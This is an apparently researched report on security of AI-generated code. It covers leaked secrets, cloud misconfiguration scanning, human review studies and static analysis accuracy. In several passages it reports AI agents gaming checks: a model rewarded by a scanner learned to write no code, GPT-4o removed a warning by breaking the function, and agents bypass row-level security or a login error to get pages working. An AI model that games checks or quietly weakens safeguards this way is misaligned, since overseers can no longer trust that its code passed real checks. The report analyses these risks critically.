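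GitGuardian also found that 3.2% of commits signed by Claude Code in 2025 leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The monthly rate for Claude Code commits peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the rate for commits without an AI signature. By December it had fallen to 13 per 1,000, and the two rates were about the same.

These figures are inconsistent. The yearly average can't be 3.2% if the worst month was 3.1%, and it should be well below 3.1% because Claude Code's use grew quickly and most of its commits came late in the year. The direction of the change is more credible than the exact rates.

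Part of the gap may come from commit size. For much of the year, Claude Code's commits had about twice as many lines as the others, so at the August peak its rate per line would have been only about 1.2 times as high. The comparison group probably also included unsigned AI-written code.

GitGuardian suggests that a better model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, helped bring the rate down, but the rate had been falling since August, before the model came out in late September. Developers may also have learned to use the tool more carefully, or the tool may have changed. Whatever the cause, the figures from early 2025 are a poor guide to the agents people use now.

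Agents also create new places for keys to leak. GitGuardian found more than 24,000 secrets connected with MCP, a standard way of linking AI models to other tools, in MCP's first full year of wide use. Early in 2026, it found over 180 secrets in public workspaces of the AI agent OpenClaw. One of these gave full control of a financial start-up's servers. These cases are weak evidence about the quality of AI-written code, since a user could have put the key in the workspace or made the workspace public.

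GitHub tries to stop key leaks with push protection. When a developer uploads commits, GitHub searches them for text in the format of a known provider's keys and refuses the upload if it finds any. A key blocked at this stage doesn't have to be cancelled, because it never reaches a public repository.

Push protection works only for formats that GitHub recognises. It misses keys from new companies more often, and GitGuardian links this to the 113,000 keys for the Chinese AI service DeepSeek that leaked in 2025. Ordinary passwords have no fixed format. Of the secrets GitGuardian found, 55.4% belonged to an identifiable provider, so even a filter that covered every provider's format would have missed the other 44.6%.

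It is unclear how many leaks push protection prevents. GitGuardian notes that the number of secrets per repository has stayed stable for years and partly credits push protection, but its data include only the leaks that got through. Measuring the effect would require knowing how many uploads GitHub refused and how many of the refused keys were real.

### Scanning the files and refusing the deployment

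Scanners such as Checkov and Trivy read infrastructure files before deployment and check each setting against a list of rules. A rule might require encryption for every database, or forbid firewalls from opening the remote login port to all addresses. Such checks are easier than tracing a visitor's input through program code, because the dangerous value is often written out in the file.

Flood recommends running such a scanner on all AI-generated infrastructure files before they go live. This is sensible, but neither Flood's study nor the one by Vargas and colleagues measures how many dangerous settings the scanners catch. Both used automated detectors to decide which files were insecure, so they could not count the dangerous settings that the detectors missed. A fair test would deploy the files in an isolated account, attack them and count how many of the successful attacks used settings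 the scanner had flagged.

A scanner also checks only the files in the repository. If someone created the shop's database on Supabase's website, the scan would find nothing about row-level security. A developer can query the database for tables where row-level security is off, which catches the original mistake but not `USING (true)`. The most direct check is to request every table with only the public key, as Wiz did. Any private data that comes back shows a real exposure, whichever setting caused it. The developer also has to test writing, because Moltbook's posts could still be changed after the first two repairs.

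A scanner's warning doesn't stop an insecure setting from being deployed if the developer can ignore it, whereas a policy rule blocks the deployment. Teams can run such rules in their deployment pipeline, but a developer with the right credentials can still change the setting on the cloud provider's website. The provider can close that gap by enforcing the rule itself. Google Cloud, for example, recommends a rule that forbids firewall settings with `0.0.0.0/0` anywhere in an organisation. The provider then rejects the setting whether it comes from a person, a Terraform file or an agent.

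Such a strict rule causes problems for any company with a public website, which has to accept visitors from everywhere. Someone must be able to grant exceptions, so the protection depends on how well they choose them. Google Cloud's report recommends these rules but gives no figures comparing companies with and without them.

It helps to block bad settings in advance because repairs are often slow. Verizon looked at weak passwords and excessive permissions in the cloud accounts of companies' suppliers and found that half of the problems were still there after almost eight months. Moltbook fixed its database in three hours, but researchers were telling it exactly which tables were open.

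### Safe defaults

Many insecure settings are defaults that the cloud platform applies when the assistant leaves out a line. If the default is safe, the omission does no harm. Since April 2023, for instance, Amazon has blocked public access to new storage buckets unless the customer turns the block off.

The share of attacks that got into Google's cloud through misconfigurations fell from 29.4% in the first half of 2025 to 21.0% in the second. Google says its safe defaults are working and suggests that automated guardrails have pushed attackers towards software flaws, but the figures don't establish this. The share that got in through software flaws rose from 2.9% to 44.5% over the same period, partly because of a serious flaw in React, a popular web toolkit. An increase that large shrinks the other shares even if the number of misconfigurations stays the same.

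Leaving out the software flaws gives a different picture:

| Way in | Share of all incidents, first and second half of 2025 | Share without software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or missing credentials | 47.1% → 27.2% | 49% → 49% |
| Misconfiguration | 29.4% → 21.0% | 30% → 38% |
| Exposed control panel or programming interface | 11.8% → 4.9% | 12% → 9% |

On this measure, misconfigurations made up a larger share of the remaining incidents. The report gives percentages but not the number of incidents, so this doesn't prove that Google's defaults failed. Google's claim about the effect of its defaults is still unverified.

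A stronger argument for safe defaults is that they turn hidden security flaws into ordinary bugs, which developers are much better at noticing. Wiz proposes that assistants turn on row-level security whenever they create a Supabase database. The shop's developer would then have seen an empty profile page at the first test and known that something was missing. With the feature off, the page worked despite the omission.

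Someone still has to fix the bug properly. An agent that sees an empty page may look for the quickest way to fill it, much as an agent in the survey of live applications got around a login error. With row-level security, the quickest way is `USING (true)`, which makes a policy allow every row. Amazon's block has the same weakness, since an agent with enough permissions can add the lines that turn it off. The company can prevent this by allowing only an account that the agent can't use to remove the protection.

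## What does human code review catch?

The colleague who reviews a pull request is often the first person to read the code other than the person who asked the assistant for it. To measure how many flaws reviewers catch, researchers have to know which flaws the code contained, so they either plant some or trace known vulnerabilities back to the reviews where the code was approved. These studies predate coding agents, but they are still the main evidence on what people notice, because newer studies of agents' pull requests count reviews and comments, not the flaws reviewers find.

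### Planted flaws

A Berkeley dissertation, *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, includes an experiment in which 30 hired reviewers were asked to look for security flaws in a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven. Their results varied widely, and those with more experience or education did no better. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

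In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) had 146 people, most of them software professionals, review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. The participants didn't know that the experiment was about security. Each reviewed code with one of two vulnerabilities. One version pasted an employee number into an SQL query, as in the login example. The other didn't check a quantity's range, so a user could gain something by entering a negative number. After the review, the researchers told participants that the code had a vulnerability, without saying which, and let those who had missed it look again.

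| Flaw | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 | 13 | 15 |
| Missing range check | 14 of 66 | 7 | 45 |

(The paper's text gives 18% for the missing range check at the first attempt, but its own counts make it 21%.)

Both flaws come from trusting user input. But SQL injection shows up as a suspicious line of code, and many participants knew the pattern from courses or work. When a check is missing, every line looks fine, and reviewers have to think of the negative number themselves. The paper describes developers as seven times more likely to find the injection, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of participants who found the injection was about three times the share who found the missing check.

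The same code also had an ordinary bug that showed up in an unusual case, and only 76 of the 146 participants found it. In the injection group, more people found the injection than the bug. So reviewers don't necessarily miss security flaws more often than other bugs, at least when the flaw is well known. Eight people who never found the missing range check said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

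### Asking reviewers to look for security

Many reviewers who found a flaw only after the warning said they had been looking for other things. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, therefore varied the instructions they gave to 150 participants, who reviewed 160 lines of Java for registering users on a website. The code wrote the user's password to an error log if a database query failed, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

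One group got no special instructions. The second was told to look for security issues and given a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups got the same instruction and a checklist, either a general one with 22 questions or one with seven questions chosen to fit this code.

| Instructions | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Look for security issues | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
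| The same, with a general checklist | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| The same, with a tailored checklist | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

Reviewers without instructions caught 12% of the flaws, while the three instructed groups together caught 54%. Giving reviewers instructions takes a team almost no effort.

The checklists made no significant difference, although both had questions that pointed to the two flaws. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and three more people did find MD5 with the tailored list. The results suggest that most of the effect comes from telling people to look for flaws, rather than where to look.

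Instructing reviewers doesn't give them the knowledge to spot a flaw, however. Most of the instructed reviewers who missed MD5 said they lacked the knowledge or experience. The only uninstructed participant to notice the logged password worked at a bank that warns its staff about this mistake. Another uninstructed participant said, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment."

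The participants also saw the instruction once, just before a single review. If a company prints the same sentence above every pull request, people may stop reading it, and the effect could be much smaller after a year.

### Caught and missed in Chromium OS

Experiments use short pieces of unfamiliar code, but Paul, Turzo and Bosu (*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, 2021) studied real reviews in Chromium OS, the open-source project behind Google's laptop operating system, where colleagues must review every change. They searched eight years of review comments for 105 security-related words, read the promising matches and confirmed 516 reviews that had caught a flaw. They then traced 239 known security bugs back to 374 reviews that had let the flawed code through.

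| Type of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failing to release memory or another resource | 71 | 4 |
| Timing errors between tasks that run at once | 182 | 23 |
| Wrong calculation, for example of a memory size | 65 | 17 |
| Missing or faulty check on input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Using a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

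These numbers are not catch rates, because the researchers collected the caught and missed flaws separately. Although 516 is 58% of the total, it doesn't follow that reviewers caught 58% of all flaws. The method may also exaggerate the differences between the two groups. A reviewer who objects to a dangerous function counts as having caught a flaw even if no attacker could have exploited it. A miss counts only if someone later reported a security bug, and that bug might be recorded as a memory error rather than a dangerous function.

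Even so, the differences between types of flaw are too large to ignore, and they fit the experiments. A reviewer can see from a few lines that code fails to release some memory, but has to follow the memory through other parts of the program to see that code uses it after its release. Missing permission checks are also hard to notice, because the review page shows the lines that changed and the check might be somewhere else in the program. A busy reviewer can easily assume that it is.

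Paul and colleagues also found that the strongest predictor of a miss was the number of folders the change touched, which correlated closely with the number of files and lines. Reviewers did better with files they had reviewed often and with authors whose code they knew. The odds of a catch were about 4.5 times as high when the change was a bug fix, perhaps because people read bug fixes more suspiciously. The number of reviewers made no significant difference.

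People who had done the most reviews in the project were more likely to miss a flaw. The researchers suggest fatigue or haste as the cause, but experienced reviewers may also get the hardest changes. In the 2021 experiment, by contrast, participants who reviewed code more frequently were more likely to find the planted flaw. Frequent reviewers may be good at finding flaws when fresh and worse after many reviews, which could explain both results, but neither study measured how many reviews someone had done that day.

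### Who reviews agents' pull requests?

Most research on agents' pull requests uses a public dataset called AIDev. Its most popular part is the set of 33,596 pull requests that Kraishan scanned for insecure patterns. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted who had reviewed them. The last two rows of the table below cover only projects with pull requests from both agents and people.

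| Pull requests | No recorded review | Only AI reviewers | At least one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| By agents, all projects | 61% | 23% | 16% |
| By agents, shared projects | 29% | 41% | 30% |
| By people, shared projects | 35% | 35% | 31% |

In the shared projects, people took part in reviewing agents' work about as often as they did each other's. The 16% in the first row therefore reflects which projects use agents more than how reviewers treat them. A maintainer can also read a change and merge it without leaving a comment, which would count as no review.

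In the shared projects, 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were orders to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. The remaining comments include real criticism but also "looks good to me", so even counting only those overstates how much inspection took place. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a study by Khelifi and colleagues in which the typical pull request had no comments on specific lines, whether an agent or a person wrote it.

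AIDev's pull requests end in July 2025, and review habits have changed since. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed a different set of projects over time. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for people's pull requests, about 14%.

This is good news only if the reviewer is independent. In the same data, 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had asked for the change. The equivalent share for people's pull requests was 21.5%. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether that developer counts as the reviewer or the author. For security, counting them as the author makes more sense, since only two participants noticed an unmentioned security problem in the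 14 coding sessions that Bappy and colleagues observed.

Other evidence suggests that agents' code takes more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human code. The extra rounds could mean reviewers were more careful or the code needed more correction. Security was one of 12 recurring themes in a separate set of 19,450 comments on agents' work. None of this shows how many flaws the reviewers missed. To find out, someone would have to plant the same flaw in pull requests labelled human-written and AI-written, and compare how often reviewers notice it.

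### Do security changes get a closer look?

*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,293 AIDev pull requests that dealt with security, for example by adding a login feature or fixing a vulnerability. Maintainers merged 61.5% of those they had decided on, compared with 77.3% of agents' other pull requests. The typical security pull request took almost four hours to close, compared with about seven minutes for the others. Security pull requests also drew more comments, averaging 2.5 compared with 1.0.

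The researchers conclude that people examine agents' security work more strictly. They found a much smaller gap in merge rates for changes written by people, 79.2% for security changes and 83.5% for others. But much of the difference comes from which agents did the work. Codex wrote about two thirds of the agents' non-security changes and only about a fifth of their security changes, and maintainers merged nearly everything from Codex, usually within minutes. Weighting each agent's non-security changes by its share of the security changes shrinks the gap from 16 percentage points to about four, roughly the same as for people.

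Size also explains some of the difference. Among pull requests with short or medium descriptions, maintainers merged security changes as often as other changes. Among those with long descriptions, they merged 53.4% of security changes and 60.2% of the rest, and the security changes took about three times as long to close.

So security changes probably do get some extra scrutiny, mostly when they are large, but it may not extend to the flaws that matter most here. The researchers found security changes by searching titles and descriptions for words such as "authentication". An agent that forgets a permission check while adding a sales report will probably describe the change only as a sales report, so the search would miss it.

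### Does volume defeat review?

In blog posts and Reddit threads about code review, Agarwal and colleagues found many developers arguing that agents write code faster than people can read it, so review must either delay everything or become a formality. Kraishan likewise concludes that review capacity is becoming the bottleneck. In the AIDev data, a typical Claude Code pull request waited 12.6 hours for its first human review, compared with one to four hours for the other agents, and it was also far larger than theirs.

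The argument assumes that reviewers have less time for each line and that they miss more as a result. The Chromium OS study supports the second claim, since reviewers missed more when changes were larger and reviews were shorter. The first is less certain. The falling share of unreviewed pull requests suggests that teams have found time for at least a nominal review. But Agarwal and colleagues also cite work by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less as they got used to agents. It could be that more changes are being reviewed, but each less thoroughly.

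Keeping changes small should help reviewers catch flaws that are visible in a few lines, and some experienced developers already limit agents to a few steps at a time. But if a 600-line change is split into six parts, reviewers still have to read all 600 lines. Splitting may also hide a missing permission check, if one part adds a page and another was supposed to restrict access to it. Small changes can also get less attention. In the data from Siddiq and colleagues, agents' pull requests with short or medium descriptions closed within minutes, whether or not they concerned security.

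The other response is to send reviewers to the riskiest changes. A hypothetical example shows when this works. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week and used to review 20 changes, spending half an hour on each. With coding agents, there are 60 changes to review, which leaves ten minutes for each. Suppose also that the reviewer catches 30% of the flaws in half an hour and 10% in ten minutes.

| What the reviewer reads | Share of all flaws caught |
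|---|---|
| All 60 changes, ten minutes each | 10% |
| The 20 riskiest, if they contain 80% of the flaws | 24% |
| The 20 riskiest, if they contain a third of the flaws | 10% |

Choosing which changes to read helps only if the team can tell which ones are risky. If its guesses are no better than chance, it gains nothing and leaves 40 changes unread. Even a perfect choice would only bring the catch rate back to 30%. With three times as many changes and the same rate of flaws, three times as many flaws would still get through.

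The 2022 experiment gives more reason for hope, because telling reviewers to look for security problems raised the catch rate even though the code change stayed the same size. A team could give that instruction only for risky changes, which might keep reviewers from starting to ignore it. Paul and colleagues suggest a similar approach, a tool that labels security-critical changes. Some open-source projects have adopted rules instead. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), these rules generally allow AI-written code if contributors disclose it and a person takes responsibility for it. Projects with such rules have longer review discussions, but that doesn't show that their reviewers catch more flaws.

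None of these studies tested a size limit or a risk label on agents' code. A team that wants to try either could sensibly start with new pages and web addresses that return private data. Broken access control was the most common type of flaw in the live vibe-coded applications, and the Chromium OS reviews seldom caught it. The reviewer can ask who is allowed to load the page and which line enforces that. These questions expose a missing check that the reviewer might overlook when reading the changed code.

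## What does static analysis of source code catch?

A scanner can check every line an agent writes, and it applies the same checks to every change. Whether it finds a flaw depends on how it searches. Most scanners match patterns in the code, trace untrusted input through it, or do both.

### Two ways to find a command injection

Suppose the online shop has a page where staff can check whether a server is reachable, and an assistant writes this:

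```
host = request.args["host"]
command = "ping -c 1 " + host
subprocess.run(command, shell=True)
```

The first line takes what the visitor typed, the second adds it to a `ping` command, and the third runs the result. Because of `shell=True`, a visitor who types `example.com; cat /etc/passwd` runs `cat /etc/passwd` as well as `ping`.

A pattern matcher begins by converting the code into a syntax tree, which records, for example, that the third line calls `subprocess.run` with `shell=True`. Spaces and line breaks make no difference. It then compares the tree with its rules. A rule for the scanner Semgrep looks much like the code it is meant to find:

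```
subprocess.run(..., shell=True)
```

The dots stand for any other arguments. The third line matches, so Semgrep prints a warning. But this rule would also flag the harmless line that Copilot wrote to stop a background service, because it checks only the call, not where the command came from.

Taint analysis checks where the command came from. It needs a list of sources, where untrusted input enters the program, and a list of sinks, where such input can do damage. On the same three lines it works like this:

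1. `request.args` is a source, so the tool marks `host` as tainted.
2. The second line builds `command` from `host`, so `command` becomes tainted too.
3. The third line passes `command` to `subprocess.run`, which is a sink, so the tool reports the whole path.

A third list contains functions that make input safe. If the second line had used `shlex.quote(host)`, which makes the command line treat the input as plain text, the tool would have removed the mark and printed nothing. The tool would also ignore a fixed command, because no visitor's input reaches it. The scanner CodeQL stores the program in a database and searches the database for such paths, including those that pass through several functions.

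The accuracy of the results depends on the lists, which *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee, 2026) describes as often incomplete or out of date. For example, if a project has its own function for cleaning input, CodeQL will raise false alarms until someone adds that function to the list.

### Why the same tools overlook a missing ownership check

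The shop also has a page that shows a customer's order:

```
@app.get("/orders/<order_id>")
@login_required
def show_order(order_id):
    order = db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = ?", (order_id,)).fetchone()
    return render_template("order.html", order=order)
```

Only logged-in customers can open the page, but the function never checks whose order it is. A customer looking at `/orders/1041` can change the number to 1042 and read a stranger's name and address. The secure version adds a condition to the query:

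```
"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = ? AND customer_id = ?", (order_id, current_user.id)
```

Neither pattern matching nor taint analysis produces a warning for the insecure version. The code calls no dangerous function for a pattern matcher to flag. Taint analysis traces `order_id` from the visitor to the database, but the placeholder makes that path safe from SQL injection.

Nothing in the code shows that orders are private. The same function would be correct for the shop's product pages, which anyone may see, so a general rule against queries without a customer ID would flag those too. A team can write its own rule that every query on `orders` must include `customer_id`, but someone has to think of the danger first, and the rule won't protect any table they forget to include.

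*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists missing permission checks among the flaws that pattern rules cannot detect. When Morkonda and colleagues looked for 12 types of weakness in assistants' code, CodeQL had no query for three of them.

### Recall on code that people wrote

Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review*, ran five free scanners on 815 commits that had contributed to known vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. They counted a commit as detected if the scanner gave any warning in a function that developers later had to repair. The best scanner, a simple pattern matcher called Flawfinder, detected 52% of commits, and CodeQL detected 46%. (The paper presents these as shares of all 815 commits, but its counts fit only the 697 where the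 researchers could locate a vulnerable function.)

This count is generous because the warning could be about something else. When the warning had to match the vulnerability's broad type, Flawfinder's rate fell to 38% and CodeQL's to 11%. The researchers also read 400 of the warnings in vulnerable functions. Only 7% concerned the actual vulnerability, 76% were irrelevant, and the rest identified either the right line or the right problem, but not both.

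At least one of the five scanners gave some warning for 78% of the commits. Some misses came from rules that were too narrow. In one case, CodeQL had rules for faulty certificate checks, but they covered a different library from the one the program used. Access control was among the weakest areas. Of 38 commits that contributed to access control vulnerabilities, only one got a warning of the matching type in a vulnerable function.

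If a warning is about the vulnerability, it should disappear once developers fix the code. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) tested this on 20,000 vulnerable and fixed versions of C and C++ code from 1,116 projects. A version counted as flagged if the scanner gave a security warning anywhere in the files the fix changed.

| Scanner | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged |
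|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 release | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer, 2024 release | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |

Except for Infer's 2024 release, the scanners flagged fixed code at least as often as vulnerable code. CodeQL's recall nearly tripled in five years, but it did so by giving more warnings about both vulnerable and fixed code.

In HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, CodeQL warned about a possible overflow in a line that added up a message's length. The actual vulnerability was that the program accepted an empty length field. Developers fixed that without changing the flagged line, so CodeQL gave the same warning afterwards.

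The comparison with fixed code shows that a warning in a vulnerable file is weak evidence that the scanner found the vulnerability, although some warnings about fixed code may be correct because a fixed file can contain other flaws. The 52% that Charoenwet and colleagues measured is therefore best read as an upper limit. They also cite a study in which seven Java scanners found and correctly classified only 12.7% of vulnerabilities.

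A scanner can report no warnings without having checked all the code. Semgrep reported success every time, but in 79% of cases its logs recorded timeouts or code it could not parse.

### Recall on code that an assistant wrote

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared scanners with human reviewers on code from GPT-4o, now an old model. The model wrote ten answers to each of 108 Python tasks, criticising and improving its own code as it worked. Each task invited one particular weakness, and the reviewers checked only for that one. One reviewer read all 1,080 samples and another read 108 of them, and they rarely disagreed.

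The reviewers judged 61% of the samples secure. Semgrep classified 60% as secure and CodeQL 80%. Although Semgrep's total was close to the reviewers', its verdicts matched theirs on only 65% of individual samples, and CodeQL's matched on 61%.

Those last two percentages are easy to mistake for recall. They are shares of all 1,080 samples, including the secure ones that a scanner correctly left alone. A program that called every sample secure would also have agreed with the reviewers 61% of the time. The paper gives recall and precision separately:

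| Samples flagged by | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| Both | 30% | 76% |

CodeQL's figures are slightly inconsistent, but it missed most of the flaws whichever figures are right. Its recall and precision imply that it agreed with the reviewers on about 67% of samples, but the reported agreement is 61%, which would mean a recall of about 26%.

The last row shows how much the scanners overlapped. At least one of them caught 34 + 54 − 30 = 58% of the insecure samples, so adding CodeQL to Semgrep raised recall only from 54% to 58%. Both missed the other 42%, whereas they would both have missed about 30% if their misses had been independent.

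Both scanners missed a flaw in code that redirects visitors to another page. The code was supposed to allow only addresses at example.com, and it tried to enforce this by checking the text of the address. An address such as `https://example.com@evil.com` may pass that check, but the browser treats `example.com` as a user name and goes to evil.com. GPT-4o often presented this code as secure.

Recall also depends heavily on the task. Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep and another scanner, Bandit, on working Python programs from DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. The scanners flagged 4% of the insecure programs on the SecEvalPlus benchmark, because many of its weaknesses have no recognisable pattern. On BaxBench, where the researchers attacked the running program, the scanners flagged 32%. They flagged 94% on RiskyPy, but that benchmark includes only tasks where a scanner had already flagged a model's solution.

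On BaxBench, attacks succeeded against 39% of the programs with a warning and 41% of all working programs, so the warnings did not help identify the insecure ones.

### When a scanner is the judge

Many studies of assistants use a scanner to decide which code is insecure. Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed nine papers on secure code generation from leading software engineering venues in 2025. Eight used scanners to evaluate the code, and in four of those nobody checked the output by hand.

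Semgrep's overall figure was accurate only because the roughly 190 insecure samples it missed were offset by the roughly 210 secure ones it wrongly flagged. With a different model or set of tasks, the two counts could differ widely, and this would not be visible in the overall figure.

Scanner-based comparisons between models or prompts can also mislead. If a new prompt makes a model replace a flaw that the scanner recognises with one it doesn't, the scan results will improve even though the code is still flawed. Several results on AI-written code carry this risk, including Veracode's pass rates and the finding that CodeQL flagged 12.1% of files crediting an AI tool. A study can reduce the risk by having people check a random sample of the code, including code without warnings, or by attacking the running program.

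Multiplying a scanner's counts by a fixed factor doesn't correct them, because the scanner's precision changes with how common flaws are. For example, CodeQL flagged about half as many of the GPT-4o samples as the reviewers did, but doubling its other results would not make them accurate.

### Why false alarms take over in real projects

Take an invented scanner that catches half of all flawed functions and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Run it on 1,000 functions from a security test and 1,000 from an ordinary project:

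| | Security test | Ordinary project |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed functions | 400 | 10 |
| Correct warnings | 200 | 5 |
| False alarms | 60 | 99 |
| Precision | 77% | 5% |

The scanner is equally good in both cases. But the ordinary project has many more sound functions, and 10% of a large number is still a lot. In general, if the scanner has recall *r*, wrongly flags a share *f* of sound functions, and a share *p* of all functions are flawed, then

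precision = *rp* ÷ (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Precision approaches zero as *p* does. A scanner that a team chose for its 77% in a test may therefore be less precise on real code than the team expected.

Sajadi and colleagues found an extreme case when they ran CodeQL on 167 versions of Java projects, each with a known vulnerability. The ten rules with the most false alarms produced 19,456 of them, or about 117 per version. These alarms pointed to 52,024 suspicious paths and locations, but only eight led to a known vulnerability. At ten minutes per alarm, checking one version would take more than two working days.

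The researchers chose the noisiest rules and counted a warning as false if it didn't lead to the known vulnerability, so some warnings counted as false may have pointed to other real flaws. They read 500 of the suspicious paths and locations to find out what had gone wrong. In 37% of cases, CodeQL missed something that made the code safe, such as a check that a file path stays inside an allowed folder. In 29%, the code was harmless where it ran, for example in a test. In another 28%, the input came from someone who could reasonably be trusted.

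Better rules can remove some of these false alarms. The researchers' improved rules removed 82% of the cases the researchers had read but only 16% of the full set, and they missed one of the eight real findings. Many false alarms depend on how a particular project works. Coding agents successfully adapted rules to individual projects in 56% to 62% of attempts when given the researchers' rules as a model, and in 28% when starting from scratch.

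Most developers want fewer than 15% to 20% of warnings to be false, according to earlier research that Sajadi and colleagues cite. At the hypothetical scanner's 5% precision, a developer who reads 20 warnings will find one flaw on average, and one who stops after ten will probably find none.

Even a correct warning may flag a flaw that attackers can't exploit. Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026) reviewed 246 security scanners in *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* and concluded that attackers can rarely exploit the flaws these tools detect. Bennett, Hall and colleagues (2024) screened 1,003 developers for *Do Developers Use Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* and found that only 20% used a scanner, and more than half of those had never adjusted its settings.

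### Sending the warnings back to the assistant

A coding assistant can revise its own code in response to static analysis warnings. In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o solve 470 Python tasks and revise each answer up to ten times using warnings from Bandit and a code quality checker. The share of answers with a security warning fell from about 44% to 14%. The share that worked rose from about 37% to 47%, probably in part because the model also received error messages from failed tests. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, and 5% of all rounds introduced new security warnings.

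But Bandit was both the adviser and the judge. The paper's own example of a successful repair shows why this matters. A function counted the rows in a table, and Bandit warned that it pasted the table's name into an SQL query. GPT-4o changed the line to this:

```
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))
```

This resembles the standard fix for SQL injection, but the database rejects the query every time because a placeholder can stand only for a value, not a table name. The function catches the error, prints a message and returns nothing. The change removes the warning, but the function no longer returns the row count.

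Lunghi and colleagues measured security independently of the scanners that gave the feedback. In their main method, Semgrep checks the program after every new line. If it finds a problem, the system deletes the code from that line onwards, adds the warning to the request and lets the model continue. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy:

| Method | Working | Working and secure | Text the model had to write |
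|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 96% | 52.5% | 1× |
| Warnings during writing | 82% | 64.4% | 1.7× |
| Repeated repair from scanner reports | 78% | 66.2% | 9.8× |
| Repeated self-criticism, no scanner | 90% | 63.5% | 18.3× |

Showing the model scanner warnings while it wrote code helped nearly as much as repeated repair and used less than a fifth as much text. But having the model criticize its own code helped almost as much without any scanner and broke fewer programs, so much of the benefit came from making the model reconsider its code.

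RiskyPy is the most favourable benchmark for scanners. No feedback method significantly improved DeepSeek's results on the other two benchmarks, and none helped the two older Qwen models on any of the three. A language model judged the security of RiskyPy's programs. It agreed with each of two human experts on almost three quarters of a sample, more often than the experts agreed with each other.

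On BaxBench, warnings during writing made things worse. The share of programs that were both working and secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%, mostly because of one rule. The task requires the server to accept connections from other machines:

```
app.run(host="0.0.0.0")
```

Semgrep flags the setting that lets a server accept connections from other machines, since it can expose a program that should stay private. The models removed this setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though the task required it and the request told them to ignore conflicting advice. They typically made the server accept connections only from its own machine, so ordinary tests and attacks both failed because they couldn't reach it. A false alarm that a developer could safely ignore can therefore lead a model to break working code.

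Some flaws also survived after the warning disappeared. On RiskyPy, this happened in 9% to 12% of the cases where a warning had interrupted the model, though the remaining flaw may sometimes have been a different one. When the scanners were used as judges, four feedback methods each produced significantly more working, secure programs for all three models. The independent judge confirmed two of these 12 improvements. The drop from 44% to 14% that Blyth and colleagues found with Bandit as judge therefore probably overstates the improvement.

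Training a model against a scanner can create the same problem. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a model for code without warnings, and the model learned to write no code, which never triggers a warning.

Feedback worked best when the repair was small and local. For example, one rule's recommended fix is to replace Python's standard XML reader with a safer one that works almost the same way. Lunghi and colleagues suggest sending the assistant only warnings that call for such repairs, after removing any that contradict the task. A team should also rerun its ordinary tests after each repair, which would have caught both the broken row count and the unreachable server.

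### In the editor, at the pull request or as a merge block

None of these studies compared the same scanner in all three places, but they do show what each place demands.

A scanner that gives warnings while code is being written has to be fast. Lunghi and colleagues left out CodeQL because it has to build a database first, which takes too long to repeat after every line. Even with Semgrep, a program that DeepSeek normally wrote in one to three seconds took 3.4 to 9.6 times as long. The advantage of scanning this early is that the developer or model is still working on the code, and little else depends on it yet.

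Static analysis has more time to run at the pull request. In tests by Charoenwet and colleagues, Flawfinder took an average of 20 seconds per commit, CodeQL almost six minutes and the slowest tool 45 minutes. They argue that this fits into the time a change already spends waiting for a reviewer.

The researchers also calculated the effect of reviewing functions in order of warnings per line, highest first. With CodeQL's warnings, a reviewer would read 13% less harmless code before reaching the first vulnerable function. Flawfinder had the highest recall but helped little because it flagged so many functions. The gain is modest, and no actual reviewers took part. But false alarms do little harm when a scanner is used this way, since they only change the reading order.

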